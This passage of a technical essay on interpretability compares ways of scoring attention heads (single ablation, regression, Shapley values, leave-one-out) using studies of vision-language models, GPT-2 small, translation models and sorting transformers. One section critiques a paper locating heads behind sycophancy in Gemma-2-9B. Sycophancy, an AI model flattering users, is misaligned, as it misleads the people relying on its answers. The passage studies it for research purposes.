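Ablating groups of heads and fitting a linear model to the results also includes states in which substitutes are missing. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, did this in ten models that answer questions about images. They asked each model to name the main object in a picture and looked for the heads that carry information from the image to the text. To ablate a head, they replaced what it reads from the image with an average.

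When heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B were ablated one at a time, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. The researchers then ablated many different groups of heads and used linear regression to predict the answer's logit from which heads were on. Each head's coefficient is its score.

If the researcher ablates each head independently with probability t, a head's regression coefficient estimates its expected marginal contribution at that rate. Two researchers could therefore run the same regression on the same network and reach opposite rankings because they ablated different shares of the heads. In the opening example, each of the four duplicates has a coefficient of 10t³, which is 0.01 at a rate of 0.1, 1.25 at 0.5 and 7.29 at 0.9. The unique component has a coefficient of 1 at every rate, so the duplicates rank above it when the rate exceeds about 0.46.

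In every model, the regression explained more than 77% of the variance in the logit on average. A linear model can fit even redundant heads fairly well, so a good fit doesn't necessarily mean that the heads work independently. If each member of an OR pair is off half the time, the regression explains 67% of the variance and gives each member a coefficient of ½. The figures for an AND pair are the same.

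The test Kim and colleagues used to check their ranking gives better evidence of redundancy. They counted how many top-ranked heads they had to switch on, with all the others off, to restore 80% of the logit, and how many they had to switch off, with all the others on, to remove 80% of it. An OR pair takes one head to restore and two to remove. An AND pair takes two to restore and one to remove. For heads whose effects add up, the two counts are equal.

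In the image models, removal took considerably more heads than restoration, and the difference grew with model size. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant heads. Both tests took fewer heads with their regression ranking than with the single-ablation ranking. This is direct evidence that measuring heads in combination can improve a ranking, although the scores are regression coefficients, not Shapley values.

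### When a part costs more than the whole

Shapley values add up to the total, so each one can naturally be reported as a share of the network's performance. In GPT-2 small, patching only some of the heads can lower performance by more than this total. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched groups of heads on their 1,000 name-completion prompts and measured how far the logit difference fell.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
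|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating the circuit alone lowers the logit difference by 129% as much as ablating every head. It also had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompts, so a few unusual cases do not explain the average. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is working, but push the model towards the wrong name when it is missing. Once the circuit is ablated, ablating these heads as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

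If the two groups are the players, the circuit has a Shapley value of about 3.50 and the other heads have 0.18. These add up to 3.68, as efficiency requires. The 0.18 is the average of the other heads' effect with the circuit present (+1.44) and with it absent (−1.08). Judged by Shapley value, the other heads contribute 5% of the total, but removing them from the intact model lowers it by 1.44, or 39%.

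The interaction between the two groups is +2.52 in coalition value. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues report −2.52 because they measure damage instead of performance.) A positive interaction in coalition value means that the components depend on each other, so redundancy does not explain this mismatch. A total that looks too small for its parts can therefore come from heads that are useful only when the circuit is present.

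### Joint damage and separate damage

The ratio of joint damage to the sum of the separate damages is 1 for an additive pair, ½ for an AND pair and unlimited for an OR pair, so a high ratio suggests that the two components are substitutes.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied a model that translates English into French. They zeroed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the part that reads the English sentence, one at a time, and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Zeroing a head changed the score significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those the score rose.

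The 96 changes add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU points, which would mean that the model translates better without these heads. Most of the individual changes are too small to distinguish from noise, but even allowing for that, they don't suggest serious damage. Yet BLEU fell to around 30 when Michel and colleagues pruned 80% of these heads, so the damage appeared only when many heads were removed together.

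They also removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In most layers this barely lowered the translation score, which would happen if the heads were duplicates or if most of them did nothing. But in the last layer that connects the English sentence to the French one, the score fell by more than 13 points.

Pruning heads across the whole model had no noticeable effect until about 20% were gone in the translation model and 40% in BERT, and then performance dropped sharply. Pruning in order of single-ablation scores gave worse results than pruning in order of a gradient-based score. The gradient score is computed only on the intact network, so its advantage did not come from testing combinations of heads. The advantage may come partly from averaging absolute effects over examples, which gives a high score to a head that helps on some sentences and hurts on others.

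*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a larger gap between joint and separate damage. Ye trained ten small transformers, each with four layers and 20 components (heads and MLP layers), to sort numbers. "Gradient Bloats" are components that rank much higher by gradient than by single ablation. Ablating one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what one would predict from the individual results.

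The ratio of 14 divides the joint damage by the average for one component instead of the sum for the group. Ye counts 35 Bloat heads across the ten models, an average of 3.5 per model, so the separate drops would add up to roughly 11 points. The joint damage is about four times that sum, which is still strong evidence of substitution.

The results also vary widely between models. In two of them, ablating the Bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on average, but ablating them together removed all of it, a loss of more than 70 points. In another, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14. Two such single drops would already add up to 18, more than the joint drop, so that model shows no hidden damage.

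These differences in ranking matter when pruning by single ablation. In a separate test on the sorting models, removing the two most extreme Bloats lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 points for the two most extreme "Hidden Heroes", which rank much higher by single ablation than by gradient.

*Gotta Catch them all* uses the same ratio for heads involved in sycophancy in the language model Gemma-2-9B, but with the labels reversed. It calls pairs with a ratio above 1 synergistic and pairs with a ratio below 1 redundant, although substitutes should have a ratio above 1.

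| Pair of heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 | Synergistic |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
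| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

A ratio below ½ means that ablating both heads changes the output less than ablating the stronger one alone. This probably happens because the two heads' effects partly cancel, so removing the second undoes some of the change from removing the first. Removing a head and its backup would not have this effect.

Reversing the labels would not be safe either. The effects in the table are KL divergences, which measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. For small changes, they grow roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads act independently and their effects on the logits add up, the ratio can therefore be anywhere from 0, when the effects cancel, to 2, when they are equal and in the same direction. All six ratios fall within that range, so none establishes redundancy or synergy.

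The paper concludes that heads 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 are backups for one another, but its list of pairs does not include 18.5 with either of the other two. It also reports that, for one form of sycophancy, ablating the top six heads together has only about a sixth of the sum of their individual effects. It attributes this to the six compensating for each other, but they cannot do so when all of them are ablated. The three heads may still be substitutes, but showing this would require a measure of sycophancy itself that barely changes when one of them is ablated and falls sharply when all three are.

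### One duplicate pair in three decisions

Suppose A and B are duplicates that perform a function worth 10, and C is a unique component worth 1. Leave-one-out gives A and B a score of 0 each, while the Shapley value gives them 5 each. Both methods give C a score of 1.

Pruning aims to remove components with as little loss as possible. Pruning by the leave-one-out ranking removes one duplicate first, without loss, but then removes the other and loses the function. Pruning by the Shapley ranking removes C first, even though a duplicate could have been removed without loss, and then removes one duplicate.

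| Components removed | Smallest possible loss | Loss under leave-one-out | Loss under Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Leave-one-out scores are therefore better for choosing one component to remove, and Shapley values are better for choosing two. Recomputing the leave-one-out scores after each removal protects the last copy and gives the best result at both steps. Recomputing the Shapley values does not help with the first step, since C still has the lowest score. In a real network, each recomputation requires ablating every remaining component again.

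The choice of "off" state matters for pruning too. *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning* (Marini, 2026) uses Shapley values to choose which of a model's blocks to protect from a method that sets half the weights to zero. The choices were consistently better when "off" meant pruned in this way than when it meant removed entirely. In one version of Llama 2 7B, protecting two of the 32 blocks cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about two thirds compared with pruning all of them.

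Suppose the aim is to knock out the function worth 10. The leave-one-out ranking puts C first, but ablating C doesn't affect that function. The Shapley ranking correctly puts A and B first, but ablating A alone has no effect. A researcher who works down the list and stops when an ablation does nothing will stop at A, while B can still perform the function fully. With eleven duplicates, even the Shapley ranking puts C first, and the function remains until every duplicate is ablated.

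When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers and the eight backups together in GPT-2 small, they removed only about half of the logit difference. A high score can suggest where to start ablating, but confirming that the function is gone requires measuring it after the joint ablation.

A list of a circuit's members should include every component that takes part. Leave-one-out lists C but misses the duplicates, A and B, even though they perform the more important function. The Shapley value lists all three, but it gives A and B 5 each, which suggests that each performs half of their shared function when either can perform all of it. A list containing only A and C would be enough to reproduce the intact network's performance perfectly, but a reader relying on it would wrongly predict that ablating A destroys the function.

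In measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the two ends of the Shapley average produce different lists for the 26-head name-completion circuit. The 26 heads with the highest patching scores include all nine of the circuit's early heads that track repeated names and preceding words, but leave out name mover 9.6 and backup head 9.0. The 26 heads with the highest restored-alone scores include both of those heads but only one of the nine early ones.
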